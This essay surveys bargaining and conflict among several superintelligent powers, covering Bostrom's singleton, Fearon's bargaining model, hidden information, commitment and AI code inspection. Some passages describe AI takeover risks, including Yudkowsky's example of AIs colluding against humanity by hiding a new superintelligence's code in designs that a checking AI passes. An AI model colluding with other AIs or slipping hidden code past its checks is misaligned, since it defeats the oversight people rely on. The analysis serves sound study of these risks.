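# Bargaining and conflict among several superintelligent powers

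## What a world with several superintelligent powers is, and what it must coordinate

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every domain. Much of the writing on the subject is about what would happen if one such system, or one government or company controlling it, ended up running the world. A smaller literature is about what would happen if several states, firms, coalitions or AI systems remained after superintelligence arrived, each strong enough that the others had to bargain with it or fight it. Each such actor is a power, and a multipolar outcome is a world in which several powers remain and none can dictate to the rest.

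These powers could gain a great deal from an agreement to stop arming against each other and divide up resources far larger than any people have fought over so far. Some people argue that very intelligent parties would see this and settle quickly, but human states have often fought even when they had a lot to gain from peace.

Whether a world with several superintelligent powers comes about depends on how far ahead the leader gets. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one actor to overpower all the others. Overpowering a nuclear-armed rival would mean disabling its arsenal with little retaliation. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that once AI does most AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow, because the best AI also produces the fastest improvements, and that the advantage eventually becomes decisive. *Will there be an AI hegemon?* puts more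 weight on the speed of the transition. It argues that a fast transition leads to American dominance, while one lasting decades gives China and the middle-sized countries many openings to improve their position.

The growing-lead argument holds only if the leader can turn its better AI into usable military superiority before its rivals steal the model, copy the methods or threaten to attack. A country with enough well-hidden warheads might deter a much smarter opponent for some time. The argument also assumes that countries do not coordinate to prevent dangerous AI development, so it leaves open whether the countries falling behind would foresee the leader's dominance and reach a deal first.

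### Coordination failures

A coordination failure is an outcome that every party likes less than another outcome they could have reached together. Arms races are the standard example. In a toy version with made-up numbers, two equal powers each have an income of 100. If neither arms, each keeps its 100. Arming costs 30, and a power that arms alone can extort 50 from the other, so it ends up with 120 and its victim with 50. If both arm, neither can extort anything and each has 70 left.

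Each power does better by arming whatever the other does. It gets 120 instead of 100 if the other is unarmed, and 70 instead of 50 if the other is armed. So both arm and get 70 each, though each would have got 100 if neither had armed. Neither has made an error in reasoning, so making both more intelligent wouldn't obviously fix the problem. The problem would be fixed if each could make its own restraint depend on the other's and check that the other's restraint is real.

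### The singleton

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) used the name "singleton" for a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an arrangement could solve problems like this for the whole world. By his definition, a singleton can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and who gets which territory.

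Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, and a friendly superintelligent machine that nobody could threaten or thwart. If all advanced cultures converged on the same values, those values and everyone who held them would together count as one. A singleton could also form if a moral code whose followers favor one another spread until everyone else was better off joining. According to a topic page on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, humanity only has to behave roughly like one coherent agent. But a government of the entire Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within its reach.

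According to Bostrom, all of these share the ability to solve global coordination problems. He listed four problems that he thought might be insoluble with many independent agencies at the top.

Superintelligent powers must coordinate to avoid dangerous arms races, which are costly even if no war follows and could end in extinction if one does. They must also avoid a race to colonize space that would burn up resources everyone could have shared.

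The third problem is extreme inequality. One state, elite group or individual might get a decisive technological lead and use it to harm everyone else or to take an enormous share of the resources. Bostrom conceded that the winner might well become a singleton itself, but argued that a singleton set up beforehand could have distributed the benefits more equally. This matters for bargaining because parties who don't yet know who will win have a motive to insure themselves against losing, and that motive weakens for whoever pulls ahead.

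The fourth is harmful evolution. Digital minds are software, so they can be copied easily. If some of them put all their resources into making more copies, they will eventually outnumber those that spend part of their income on art, leisure or kindness. A power that restrains its own population loses ground to one that doesn't. Bostrom saw no firm reason to expect such pressures to push in good directions. A singleton could change what gets rewarded, for everyone at once.

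### The case against

Bostrom thought singletons could be good, bad or neutral. His main worry was that a singleton that goes bad takes the whole civilization with it, whereas the rest of the world remains when a single state goes bad. He listed safeguards that a divided world has and a bad singleton would lack. Competitors overtake a state that stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system. Its people can emigrate, other states can intervene, technology leaks in from abroad, and reformers can point to somewhere that works better. A good singleton could keep some of these safeguards by deliberately maintaining different societies within itself, but they would then depend on the singleton being good, which is uncertain.

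He also listed the burdens of bureaucracy and the risks of creating a singleton, especially if one nation tried to do so by force against opponents with significant strength. A singleton might last forever if surveillance and similar technologies let it stop every internal challenge. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper on how many superintelligences to expect, suggests that humans are less likely to lose all influence when several exist.

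Even so, Bostrom judged it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He based this partly on the historical trend from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies. The trend has exceptions, such as the breakup of empires, which largely explains why the United Nations has grown from 51 founding members to 193. He also expected better surveillance and reliable lie detection to help a singleton form, and wider use of cryptography to hinder a centralized one.

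### A treaty can be a singleton

Bostrom's definition of a singleton is broad enough to include several powers bound by an effective treaty. Suppose five powers sign a treaty that ends their arms races, divides up space, limits the copying of digital minds and stops anyone from building the means to overturn it. If the treaty works, the five have created a singleton by his definition, because the treaty's institutions can put down threats to the arrangement and control the major features of the domain, and no authority stands above or beside them. The five parties can still have different goals and forms of government, since a singleton "need not be monolithic". Bostrom compared it to a liberal democracy, which contains an enormous variety of people pursuing their own ends.

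Weaker agreements don't qualify. For example, an arms control pact that any party can leave on six months' notice has no means of preventing its own collapse, and it leaves the highest-level decisions with whoever made them before.

*Pause at least after unipolarity*, a 2026 post in favor of a very long halt to AI development, draws the line in much the same place. It predicts something like a worldwide monopoly on violence, and counts a peacefully assembled coalition with such a monopoly as "unipolar", along with a victorious country or a misaligned AI (one whose goals differ from those its makers intended). The coalition would ideally leave countries sovereign in everything except military matters and the building of more powerful AIs. The author hesitates to call this a world government, but it could still be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, since a world government in the ordinary sense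 is only one type of singleton.

If several powers want all their global coordination problems solved, they want a singleton of some kind, though they may disagree violently about which kind. It is therefore misleading to frame the choice as one between a singleton and several powers. It is more useful to ask how the powers would form a singleton, on whose terms, and after how many years of arming and how much destruction. The broad definition also makes the prediction that a singleton will form much easier to satisfy than it sounds, since a world of strong treaties would confirm it just as well as a world empire.

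### How a divided world might unify

Bostrom returned to the subject in chapter 11 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014), arguing that even if several powers emerge from the transition to machine intelligence, a singleton could still form later.

A multipolar world could survive the first transition to superintelligence and still give way to a single dominant power in a second. Suppose that the first superintelligent minds are brain emulations (software copies of human brains), and that these later invent a much better kind of AI. Development by then would be so fast that even a short lead over the next power could give the leading one a decisive strategic advantage.

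It could also happen through growth. Large organizations today lose much of their effort to employees whose interests differ from the organization's. Copies of a single mind might not have this conflict. Carl Shulman, in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that evolutionary pressures would favor groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. If he is right, one of the usual limits on the size of firms and states would weaken, and powers may become fewer and larger, though two or more rival superorganisms could still remain.

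The powers could also unify by treaty. The blog summary *Superintelligence* (2020) reproduces the benefits Bostrom saw in this, which overlap with his list from 2005. The powers could avoid wars and arms races, and settle space at the pace best for everyone collectively. They could coordinate work on more advanced machine intelligence so that everyone has time to vet new designs, and postpone other developments that might threaten human survival. Worldwide rules could guarantee a standard of living, though Bostrom noted that this would require some form of population control. Such rules could also protect emulations and other digital minds from exploitation.

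The difficulty is getting the parties to comply, since each wants the others bound by the treaty but may profit from cheating. Bostrom considered whether the parties could build an AI to enforce the treaty, which would require all of them to trust the AI.

In a quick settlement, the powers' AI systems might do most of the negotiating. Within weeks, each side would have a detailed estimate of how a war would end and what each side would lose, and the estimates would roughly agree. The negotiators would find a division inside the bargaining range (the set of divisions that each side prefers to fighting), write rules for inspection, and hand enforcement to an institution or a machine that every side accepts. The arms race would be over a few months after superintelligence arrives. A settlement this quick probably takes preparation. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025),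 a research group's report, warns that events will move much faster than human institutions can, and that even a superintelligence that does what people want cannot solve every problem for them. It recommends starting early on some solutions, including agreements to share power. The best-known precedent is the Baruch Plan, a 1946 United States proposal to put nuclear technology under an international authority. The Soviet Union refused because it expected its opponents to outvote it there.

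On the slow path, the powers have no such treaty, or only narrow ones. Each keeps its own arsenal and AI research, hides what it can, and threatens to sabotage any rival project that looks like a bid for dominance. None attacks, because the losses would be too great, but they spend much of the new wealth on weapons and on guarding against surprise. Any technical advance by a rival might be the start of Bostrom's second transition, so even after a quiet decade no power can assume it is safe. The rivalry could end in a treaty, in a war, or with one side pulling ahead, or it could just continue.

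### Guesses at the odds

In 2026, one author guessed the probabilities of the main outcomes. "Unipolar" here means that one nation gets a decisive strategic advantage and uses it to control the future. "Multipolar" means that no nation has such an advantage until at least the end of the century. "Catastrophe" means that humanity is destroyed or disempowered. The author guessed how likely the leading AI project was to attempt a given outcome, then multiplied that by a guess at how likely the attempt was to avoid catastrophe.

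| Outcome attempted | Chance of the attempt | Chance it avoids catastrophe | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unipolar | 2/3 | 1/4 | 1/6, about 17% |
| Multipolar | 1/3 | 3/4 | 1/4, or 25% |

The remaining probability, 7/12 or about 58%, is for catastrophe. Failed bids for dominance, in the first row, contribute 2/3 × 3/4, or 50 percentage points, and failed attempts at a multipolar world contribute only about 8. The author reasons that a racing project cuts corners on safety, and thinks the most likely outcome is an AI takeover while nations are still trying to beat each other.

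All three independent inputs are one person's judgment, and the results change considerably with them. If both attempts were equally likely, the same success rates would give a 12.5% chance of a unipolar outcome, 37.5% of a multipolar one and 50% of catastrophe.

Bostrom would class two of the author's multipolar stories as singletons if they worked. In one, the nuclear states move all advanced AI development into a single jointly inspected complex and build one superintelligence to serve them all. The other ends in a treaty enforced by AIs. So the 25% is not an estimate of how often the world stays without a singleton.

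The same ambiguity affects *Will transformative AI result in a singleton* (2023), a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus. Its 59 forecasters put the chance of a singleton at 33%. The question contrasts a singleton with "a multipolar world", and a forecaster who expects a strong treaty could reasonably answer either way.

A similar forecast has failed before. In 1950 the philosopher Bertrand Russell predicted that, barring something quite unforeseeable, one of three things would happen by the end of the century: human life would end, civilization would collapse into barbarism, or a single government would hold a monopoly on the major weapons of war. The century ended with several nuclear powers still armed against each other.

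## Why fighting is puzzling when a deal would leave both sides better off

A war uses up resources that the two sides could have shared. Both know this before they start, so they could agree to divide things roughly as a war would have, and also share what the war would have destroyed. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon (1995) called their failure to do so the central puzzle about war. He argued that several familiar explanations don't solve it. For example, the lack of a world government to stop states from attacking each other doesn't explain why they would choose a destructive war over a deal that would leave both better off.

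### The bargaining range

In Fearon's model, two sides, A and B, disagree over how to divide something, such as a territory, whose total value is 1. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p, and otherwise B does. Whoever wins, A loses an amount a and B loses an amount b from fighting, in the same units as the prize. We assume for now that both are risk-neutral, meaning they value a gamble at its average payoff.

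A expects p − a from a war, so it prefers any larger share to fighting. B expects 1 − p − b. If A gets a share x, B gets 1 − x, which is better than war for B as long as x is below p + b. Any share for A in the bargaining range, between p − a and p + b, is therefore better than war for both. The range has width a + b, the total value lost by fighting, so there is room for a deal whenever that loss is above zero.

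For example, let p = 0.6, a = 0.10 and b = 0.15. A expects 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50 from fighting, and B expects 0.40 − 0.15 = 0.25. Both therefore prefer any deal that gives A between 0.50 and 0.75. If they settle in the middle, at 0.625, each is 0.125 better off than if they fought.

Suppose A now holds only 0.30 and would rather fight than leave things as they are. Many explanations of war go no further than this. But B would do better to hand over another 0.20, because it would keep 0.50 instead of the 0.25 it expects from fighting. Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, pointed out that in models like this, if both sides are fully informed, the satisfied side always prefers appeasement to war, however much it has to concede. He thought this fit some history badly, such as the case of Britain in 1939, which became more willing to fight as it grew surer of what Hitler wanted.

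A deal can be better than war for both sides and still leave one of them worse off than it was before. If B held 0.70 before A grew strong, every division in the range leaves B with less than it had. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) makes this point about humans bargaining with far more capable AI. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if bargaining failed, and for humans that may be less than they had before AI.

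### Attitudes to risk

A war is a gamble, so sides that dislike risk will accept worse deals to avoid fighting. The table uses the same p, a and b, with the costs now measured in units of value, and varies only how much each side values a share x of the prize.

| Attitude to risk | Value of a share x | A's smallest acceptable share | Largest share B will let A have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse | √x | 0.25 | 0.94 |
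| Risk-neutral | x | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Slightly risk-seeking | x to the power 1.2 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Strongly risk-seeking | x² | 0.71 | 0.50 |

In the last row A wants more than B will give, so no division of the prize is better than war for both.

Fearon doubted that many leaders have been risk-seeking when the downside was losing a war, with Hitler as a possible exception. Whether AI systems would be risk-seeking depends on their goals. Shulman argued that, with a narrow class of exceptions, AIs would tend to be risk-averse about resources. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs to be risk-averse, which suggests that they may not become so without it. In the paper's example, humans would have to offer more than half the universe to deter an AI that values resources in proportion to their amount and has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. A very risk-averse AI with the same chance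 would settle for a payment worth about $394 today, even if it thought there was only a 51% chance that humans would pay. But no payment would deter an AI that was almost certain to win.

These examples are about deals between humans and misaligned AIs, but the same arithmetic applies to two superintelligent powers. A power that always wants more of something may be close to risk-neutral and so have a fairly narrow bargaining range.

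### The argument for a quick bargain

The bargaining range only shows that acceptable deals exist. To conclude that superintelligent powers would soon agree on one and keep it, you need more premises:

1. Fighting is costly to both sides.
2. Each side can learn the other's strength and resolve (its willingness to fight).
3. The sides can make promises that bind even while power shifts between them.
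4. They can settle on one deal among the many that both prefer to war.
5. They can see breaches of the deal.
6. They can punish breaches or prevent them.

If all these conditions hold, the powers know roughly which deals all of them would accept and can rely on whichever one they choose. Further arming would only waste resources, so they should settle soon.

Wei Dai's mailing-list post *trade or merge?* (2008) gives one reason to think AIs could meet these conditions. Two companies that want to cooperate can trade or merge. Trading involves haggling, enforcing contracts and missing opportunities because each company knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to keep managers and employees working for the company rather than for themselves. Dai suggested that merging might be much more attractive for AIs, which could build a third AI to pursue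 a combination of their goals. If the new AI took over the resources of both, neither of the original AIs would have the means to break the deal.

Two AIs that merge into one still have to bargain over how much weight each one's goals get, and each has to check that the new AI has the agreed goals. This check may be hard if the goals are spread through a neural network and nobody can write them down.

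In *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022) imagined 20 superintelligences with different goals, plus humanity. He thought the obvious outcome was that the 20 would cooperate with each other and leave humanity out, because they could reason about each other's code, which humans can't do reliably.

He gave the example of an AI that secretly wants paperclips and checks designs made by another AI, which secretly wants staples. The designer could commit to sharing half the universe with any checker that lets its designs through, and a smart enough checker could verify the commitment and act on it. Or the designer could hide in its designs the code for a new superintelligence that would visibly divide the universe between the two.

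If Yudkowsky is right about the code, superintelligences could verify each other's promises and perhaps enforce them. His example is less informative about how they would choose a deal. An even split is natural for two AIs in similar positions, but a power that thinks it would probably win a war has a reason to ask for more.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) expresses more doubt that intelligence helps. It argues that bargaining between parties with private information fails because of their incentives rather than a lack of ability, so general progress in AI may not fix the problem by default. A smarter negotiator may be better at finding out what the other side knows, but it is also better at bluffing.

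### The causes of costly conflict

Fearon found two explanations for war between rational states convincing. States may hide how strong or determined they are to get a better deal, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal. He accepted that war over a prize that can't be divided was logically possible, but found this explanation less convincing.

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) extended this list for AI systems in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*. They use "costly conflict" to mean, in effect, a coordination failure, and "rational agents" to mean agents that maximize expected utility. In the table, an equilibrium is a situation in which no side could do better by changing only its own behavior.

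| Cause | How it leads to conflict |
|---|---|
| Private information that a side can't or won't disclose | The other side demands too much because it can't tell how strong or determined its opponent is |
| Inability to commit | A side fights because it can't rely on the other's promises |
| An indivisible prize and no usable lottery | The few possible ways to settle all leave some side preferring war |
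| A bad equilibrium | Neither side cooperates because each correctly expects the other not to, though mutual cooperation would also have been stable |
| Miscoordination | Each stands firm because it thinks the other will probably give way |
| Fear of punishment for cooperating | A side refuses to cooperate because it suspects the other punishes cooperators |

Clifton and colleagues believe that this list is exhaustive, except for a few implausible edge cases. Their argument, which they call informal, works by elimination. If nobody has secrets, and the sides can make promises that depend on each other's promises and can use a shared lottery, then a result in game theory implies that there is an equilibrium with no costly conflict. So if there is no such equilibrium, either someone has secrets or the sides lack at least one of these abilities.

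That leaves cases where a good equilibrium exists but the sides don't reach it. They may be stuck in a worse equilibrium, or in no equilibrium at all because one side has misjudged what another will do. Misjudgment can take the form of miscoordination or fear of punishment. Clifton and colleagues consider fear of punishment implausible and think agents are unlikely to get stuck in a bad equilibrium, so they mostly discuss private information, commitment and miscoordination.

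The list has no separate entries for monitoring and enforcement because a failure of either makes promises unreliable. It also leaves out plain mistakes and treats each power as a single agent.

Clifton and colleagues accept that AIs may become much better than humans at disclosing information and making commitments, for instance by letting rivals inspect copies of them. But they worry that these abilities may come too late. Early AIs may be able to start a destructive war before they can design trustworthy successors, and a power that spends time making its AIs more transparent may fall behind one that doesn't. Better disclosure and commitment also wouldn't solve miscoordination, since a power may have to commit to its demands before it knows what the others have committed to.

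### Is fighting always costly to both sides?

Whether fighting leaves the sides worse off depends on what they want. A spiteful side counts harm to the other as a gain. If each side in the risk-neutral example subtracts half of the other's payoff from its own, the bargaining range shrinks from 0.50–0.75 to about 0.58–0.67. If each subtracts all of the other's payoff, the only division left is 0.625, and both sides are indifferent between that and war.

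An unforgiving side would rather punish its opponent indefinitely than accept less than the settlement it prefers. If A insists on at least 0.70, B can give in and still do better than it would by fighting. But if B is also unforgiving and insists on at least 0.40, they will fight.

Clifton and colleagues think it quite unlikely that one side would lose nothing at all from conflict by its own standards, as would happen if it cared only about hurting the other. They worry more about milder versions of such preferences. They call the whole spectrum, including risk-seeking, "conflict-prone preferences" because all of these preferences shrink the set of deals that both sides prefer to war. With fewer such deals, a bluff or a broken promise is more likely to end in fighting.

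AIs could pick up spiteful preferences in training. If developers select the AIs that do best relative to their opponents, an AI can get ahead by giving up some of its own score to lower everyone else's by more. Evolutionary game theorists have shown that similar pressures can favor spite and aggression toward outsiders in living things, though we can't infer from this analogy how strong the effect would be in AI training. Developers could avoid training environments that reward spite, but it would be harder to remove the same pressure from a contest between the powers themselves, where a power that becomes richer but falls behind may later lose everything.

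An AI trained on human choices might also copy biases toward conflict that the humans wouldn't endorse on reflection, as Clifton and colleagues point out. And if a government does want to hurt its rival, an AI that serves it faithfully will bargain with that aim.

### Prizes that can't be divided

A bargaining range doesn't help two sides avoid war if all the possible settlements fall outside it. The immediate dispute behind the Franco-Prussian War was over which prince would take the Spanish throne, which could not be divided between them.

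Fearon thought states could get around most such problems. The side that gives up the prize can get money or concessions on other issues in return. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. The sides could also take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts and so avoided wars between their families. Rival princes could in principle have alternated as king of Spain, but the idea broke so many conventions that no government could have won support for it at home.

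In the risk-neutral example, A and B could hold a lottery for the whole prize. Both would prefer it to war if it gave A a chance of winning between 0.50 and 0.75, because one side would still take everything, as in a war, but nothing would be destroyed. The same lottery would also work for the strongly risk-seeking sides that couldn't agree on any division.

After the draw, however, the loser has nothing, while going to war would still be worth 0.50 to A or 0.25 to B. The loser will therefore prefer to fight unless something binds it to accept the result. For this reason, Powell argued that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. Even when the prize can't be divided, there are deals that both sides prefer to fighting, but the sides can't commit to keeping them.

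Superintelligent powers could divide many of the things they might fight over, such as energy, computing power and regions of space. Control of the strongest military or of the only permitted AI project would be harder to share. They could hold a lottery for it, but the winner might become too strong for anyone to make it keep its other promises.

### Leaders who gain from a war

A war can harm a country but benefit its leaders, if they get the gains while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses. Suppose A's leader feels only 0.02 of the 0.10 that A loses by fighting, and gains personal power worth 0.20. War is then worth 0.60 − 0.02 + 0.20 = 0.78 to the leader. B will concede at most 0.75, so the leader chooses war, although any share above 0.50 would have been better for the country. B could try to bribe the leader to accept a deal, but might struggle to offer anything as attractive as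 emergency powers.

Fearon considered this kind of explanation very important in practice but left it out of his article. Clifton and colleagues' list of causes doesn't cover it either, because they assume each power has one set of preferences. Advanced AI could make the problem better or worse. A power that consisted of one AI system, or many copies of it, might have no separate leaders to gain from a war. But a human ruler with an automated army would need less cooperation from the people who would suffer in a war.

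### When the costs are small compared with the prize

A much stronger side may also lose very little by fighting, and so have little reason to bargain. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's model to humans and AIs of roughly equal power, and argues that they would be unusually likely to disagree about who would win. He leaves out AIs that are far stronger than humans, because the losses from conflict shrink as the gap in power grows. In a multipolar outcome, by definition, no power is that far ahead of the others, but together they could be that far ahead of everyone else.

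Even between equals, the costs of war can be small in the model, because they are measured relative to the value of the prize. A war that ruined the Earth would be a catastrophe for the people on it, but for a power that cares mainly about the resources of billions of galaxies, the damage might be a tiny fraction of what it hopes to win. If a and b are each 0.001 and p is still 0.6, the bargaining range runs from 0.599 to 0.601. Both sides still prefer a deal in that range to war, but they now have to agree almost exactly on A's chance of winning. In the original example, A's estimate of that chance could be up to 25 percentage points higher than B's before the range disappeared. Here the range disappears once the gap exceeds 0.2 points.

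## Hidden strength and resolve

Each side in a dispute usually knows more than its opponent about its own weapons and willingness to fight. A side that can't tell how tough its opponent is may gamble on a demand that only a weak opponent would accept. If the opponent turns out to be tough, the two sides fight, even though some way of dividing what they were fighting over would have been better for both.

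### A gamble that risks war

Suppose A and B are dividing a prize worth 1, both are risk-neutral, and each would win a war with probability 0.5. Fighting would reduce A's payoff by 0.10. It would reduce B's by 0.05 if B is tough and 0.30 if B is weak, and only B knows which it is. A expects 0.40 from a war. A tough B expects 0.45, so it will accept a deal that gives A up to 0.55. A weak B expects 0.20, so it will accept one that gives A up to 0.80.

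A makes a single demand, and B either accepts it or fights. The last column of the table assumes a 60% chance that B is tough.

| A's demand | A's payoff if B is tough | A's payoff if B is weak | A's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 0.80 | 0.40 (war) | 0.80 | 0.56 |

If q is the chance that B is tough, the higher demand gives A an average of 0.80(1 − q) + 0.40q, or 0.80 − 0.40q. This is more than the 0.55 from the lower demand whenever q is below 0.625. At q = 0.6, A accepts a 60% chance of war to raise its average payoff by 0.01.

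Compared with the safe demand, the gamble reduces a weak B's payoff by 0.25 and leaves a tough B's unchanged, so B loses 0.10 on average. A gains only 0.01 of that, and war destroys the other 0.09 on average.

A learns nothing when B says it is tough, even if B is telling the truth, because a weak B would gain 0.25 if A believed the same claim and so would make it too. Making A more intelligent wouldn't help by itself, because A has already made the best demand it can with what it knows.

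Even a tough B that can prove its toughness might not bother, because A would respond by demanding 0.55, which leaves B with exactly what it expects from fighting. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) analyzes situations like this, where one side would offer the other the bare minimum if it knew the other's type. It finds that, in some equilibria, a party with evidence can end up worse off than if it had none. B has a positive reason to prove its toughness only if A will share some of the savings from peace.

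### Learning by fighting

Fighting can reveal a side's strength in a way that talk can't, because a weak side finds it harder to keep fighting. *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations* (Slantchev, 2003) models war as a series of battles with an offer before each one. If one side refuses the other's offer, they fight over a single military objective, and then the side that refused makes a counteroffer. The war ends when they agree or when one side has lost everything. If both sides know the chance of winning each battle, the side that receives the first offer accepts it and they never fight.

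Two powers may fight if one side doesn't know the odds of winning. That side can then learn from the battles and from how its opponent bargains. Luck affects who wins a battle, but neither side can fake the result. Offers and refusals are easier to manipulate, yet in Slantchev's model they reveal more than the battles do.

In Robert Powell's related model, the uninformed side starts with a harsh offer and improves it each time the other side refuses. In the example above, A would first demand 0.80 and lower its demand if B kept fighting. But if A lowered it too fast, even a weak B would refuse the first demand. Suppose one round of fighting costs a weak B 0.05, and A then drops its demand to 0.55. A weak B would get 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40 by refusing the first demand, but only 0.20 by accepting it.

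Once the sides' expectations are close enough, they learn nothing useful from further fighting and can settle. Slantchev called this the Principle of Convergence. The sides only have to agree on how likely each outcome is, not on who would win. This also explains how a weak state could rationally attack a stronger one it has no hope of defeating. If the stronger state slightly overestimates its opponent, the weaker one may get better terms by fighting a short war and then settling.

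A war caused only by private information should end once the sides' beliefs converge. Superintelligent opponents might get there quickly. Fearon, in *Fighting rather than Bargaining*, notes that fully rational parties can learn the odds from each other's bargaining, which pushes them toward a rapid settlement. But Fearon and Jin (2021), in *Armed Conflict Bargaining*, found that when the hidden information is about military capability, wars can last quite a long time under reasonable assumptions, even if the sides can make frequent offers.

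Superintelligences might learn more than humans would from each battle. However, in Slantchev's model they would learn over many battles, each of which moves the front by one step. If an opening attack could destroy most of an arsenal, the powers might discover the true odds only after most of the damage was done. They would therefore have a strong reason to look for a way to learn the odds without fighting.

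### Proving strength

Suppose B can prove how costly it would find a war, for instance by letting A inspect its forces and AI systems. Suppose also that the cost could be 0.05, 0.15 or 0.30, and that A makes better offers to opponents with lower costs. If B's cost is 0.05, it will prove it. A therefore knows that if B stays silent, its cost is 0.15 or 0.30. If B's cost is 0.15, it will prove that too, so that A doesn't assume it is 0.30. So if B proves nothing, A can infer that its cost is 0.30.

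Economists call this "unraveling". Grossman and Milgrom each described it in 1981, and under their conditions, all private information comes out as long as it can be proved. Unraveling can fail if proof takes a lot of resources, or if A isn't sure that B can provide any, because a strong B that can't prove its strength looks the same as a weak B that chose to stay silent.

It can also fail if the proof would expose something else. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of a country with a weak point in one of two places. Its rival would gain from a sneak attack on the right place but lose more than that from an attack on the wrong one, so the rival doesn't attack while it has to guess. Inspectors sent to measure the country's army would also find the weak point. DiGiovanni and Clifton show that if the rival thinks the country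 is probably weak, a strong country may refuse inspection and end up at war.

Suppose we add such a weak point to the earlier example. If A attacks the right place, it gains 0.05 and B loses 0.10. If it attacks the wrong place, A loses 0.08. A would lose 0.015 on average by guessing, but an inspection would show it where to strike. Peace with a tough B saves 0.15, and if A shared this equally, B would gain 0.075 from proving its toughness. But B would then lose 0.10 to the sneak attack, so it is better off keeping quiet and fighting if it has to.

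A superintelligent power might have many secrets of this kind, such as the locations of its warheads or a flaw in its software. Clifton points out that unraveling would work again if a power could prove its strength without revealing the weak point, but it may be hard to limit what an inspection reveals.

### Copies that inspect each other

B might disclose its private information if A first made a binding commitment not to exploit it. In Clifton's example, one side discloses its military strength along with a secret technology. The two sides then hold a lottery that gives the disclosing side the same chance of winning as a war would, and the other side has committed not to use the secret against it.

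DiGiovanni and Clifton worked out what such conditional disclosure could achieve in a game where each party hands its decisions to a device that can take into account which devices the others have chosen. The agreed device discloses its owner's secrets to every party that also chose the agreed device, then carries out a deal that depends on everyone's secrets. If one party chooses anything else, the others' devices disclose nothing to it and punish it.

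DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that the parties can reach any feasible outcome in equilibrium, including those in which nothing is wasted, as long as each expects to do at least as well as it could under the others' punishment. An earlier theorem by Françoise Forges covered only outcomes where nobody would gain by lying about their type. They could drop this restriction because the parties in their game can verify what the others disclose.

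In our example, A could take 0.55 from a tough B and 0.75 from a weak one, with no war in either case. This peace depends on A's commitment to fight if B doesn't reveal itself, which is why a weak B would agree to do so. The theorem shows only that a peaceful equilibrium exists, so the parties could still end up in another equilibrium.

Devices that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves would reject a rival's program that does the same thing but is written differently. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore describe programs that decide by simulating each other. Such programs could loop endlessly, with A's program simulating B's program simulating A's, and so on. They adapted a solution by the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld, in which a program cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε and otherwise checks how its counterpart behaves toward it. The unconditional cooperation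 ends the loop but occasionally lets a cheat benefit. The most a cheat can gain is the largest payoff in the game multiplied by ((1 − ε)⁻² − 1), which is about 2% of that payoff if ε is 1%.

The programs must not be able to tell whether they are in a simulation. A program that could tell might cooperate whenever another program was simulating it and cheat when the decision was real.

AIs that don't want to hand over their code could put copies of themselves in a secure box. The copies would read each other's full code but couldn't act outside the box. They would report back only the actions they agreed on and whatever information each side had agreed to disclose. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete its contents. DiGiovanni and Clifton say this needs no mediator, though both sides would have to trust the box.

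They call their framework an idealized standard that no current AI system or human institution meets. A party would have to show that the code it shared controls its behavior. If developers trained their AIs separately, the AIs might not understand each other's commitments, which could be implicit in the numbers that make up a neural network. A copy also can't reveal what it doesn't know, so a government that hid an arsenal from its own AI could pass this test. Its rivals would therefore still want to inspect physical sites.

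### Why disclosure may fail or come too late

Clifton gives three reasons why even very capable AIs might fail to disclose enough to avoid a war. Two apply mainly early on. Competitive pressure may discourage powers from making their AIs more transparent, and AIs may be able to start a destructive war before they can examine a rival's mind or redesign their own.

Even mature superintelligences would face limits on computation. A large civilization's willingness to fight may depend on too many details for anyone to summarize. To find out what it would do in a crisis, a rival might have to run computationally demanding simulations of it in many hypothetical situations, and check that the civilization it was given to simulate was the real one. The difference in speed between the two sides may matter less here than the size of what they have to inspect.

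Clifton also warns that while perfect disclosure and commitment might remove these causes of conflict, partial improvements in both might increase the losses. For example, an AI whose threats have become more credible may decide to make more of them.

### Measuring an AI's strength

A power can disclose its strength only if it knows how strong it is. Goldstein argues that AI capabilities are unusually hard to estimate. Nobody knows how to turn a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of winning a war. AIs might fight mainly over data and networks, and there are no earlier wars of this kind to learn from. Their strategies emerge from training and can surprise people in new situations. They may also make decisions within nanoseconds, and it is hard to predict how that would affect the outcome.

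Goldstein accepts that the two sides could be equally uncertain and still agree on the odds. He expects humans and AIs to disagree because they may analyze the same data differently, and because many humans may assume that AIs will always be docile. Such disagreement seems less of a problem for two powers that both rely on superintelligent advisers, especially if those advisers have similar training. But his point that it is easier to lie about a secret weapon when nobody has a good estimate of what is possible applies to them as well.

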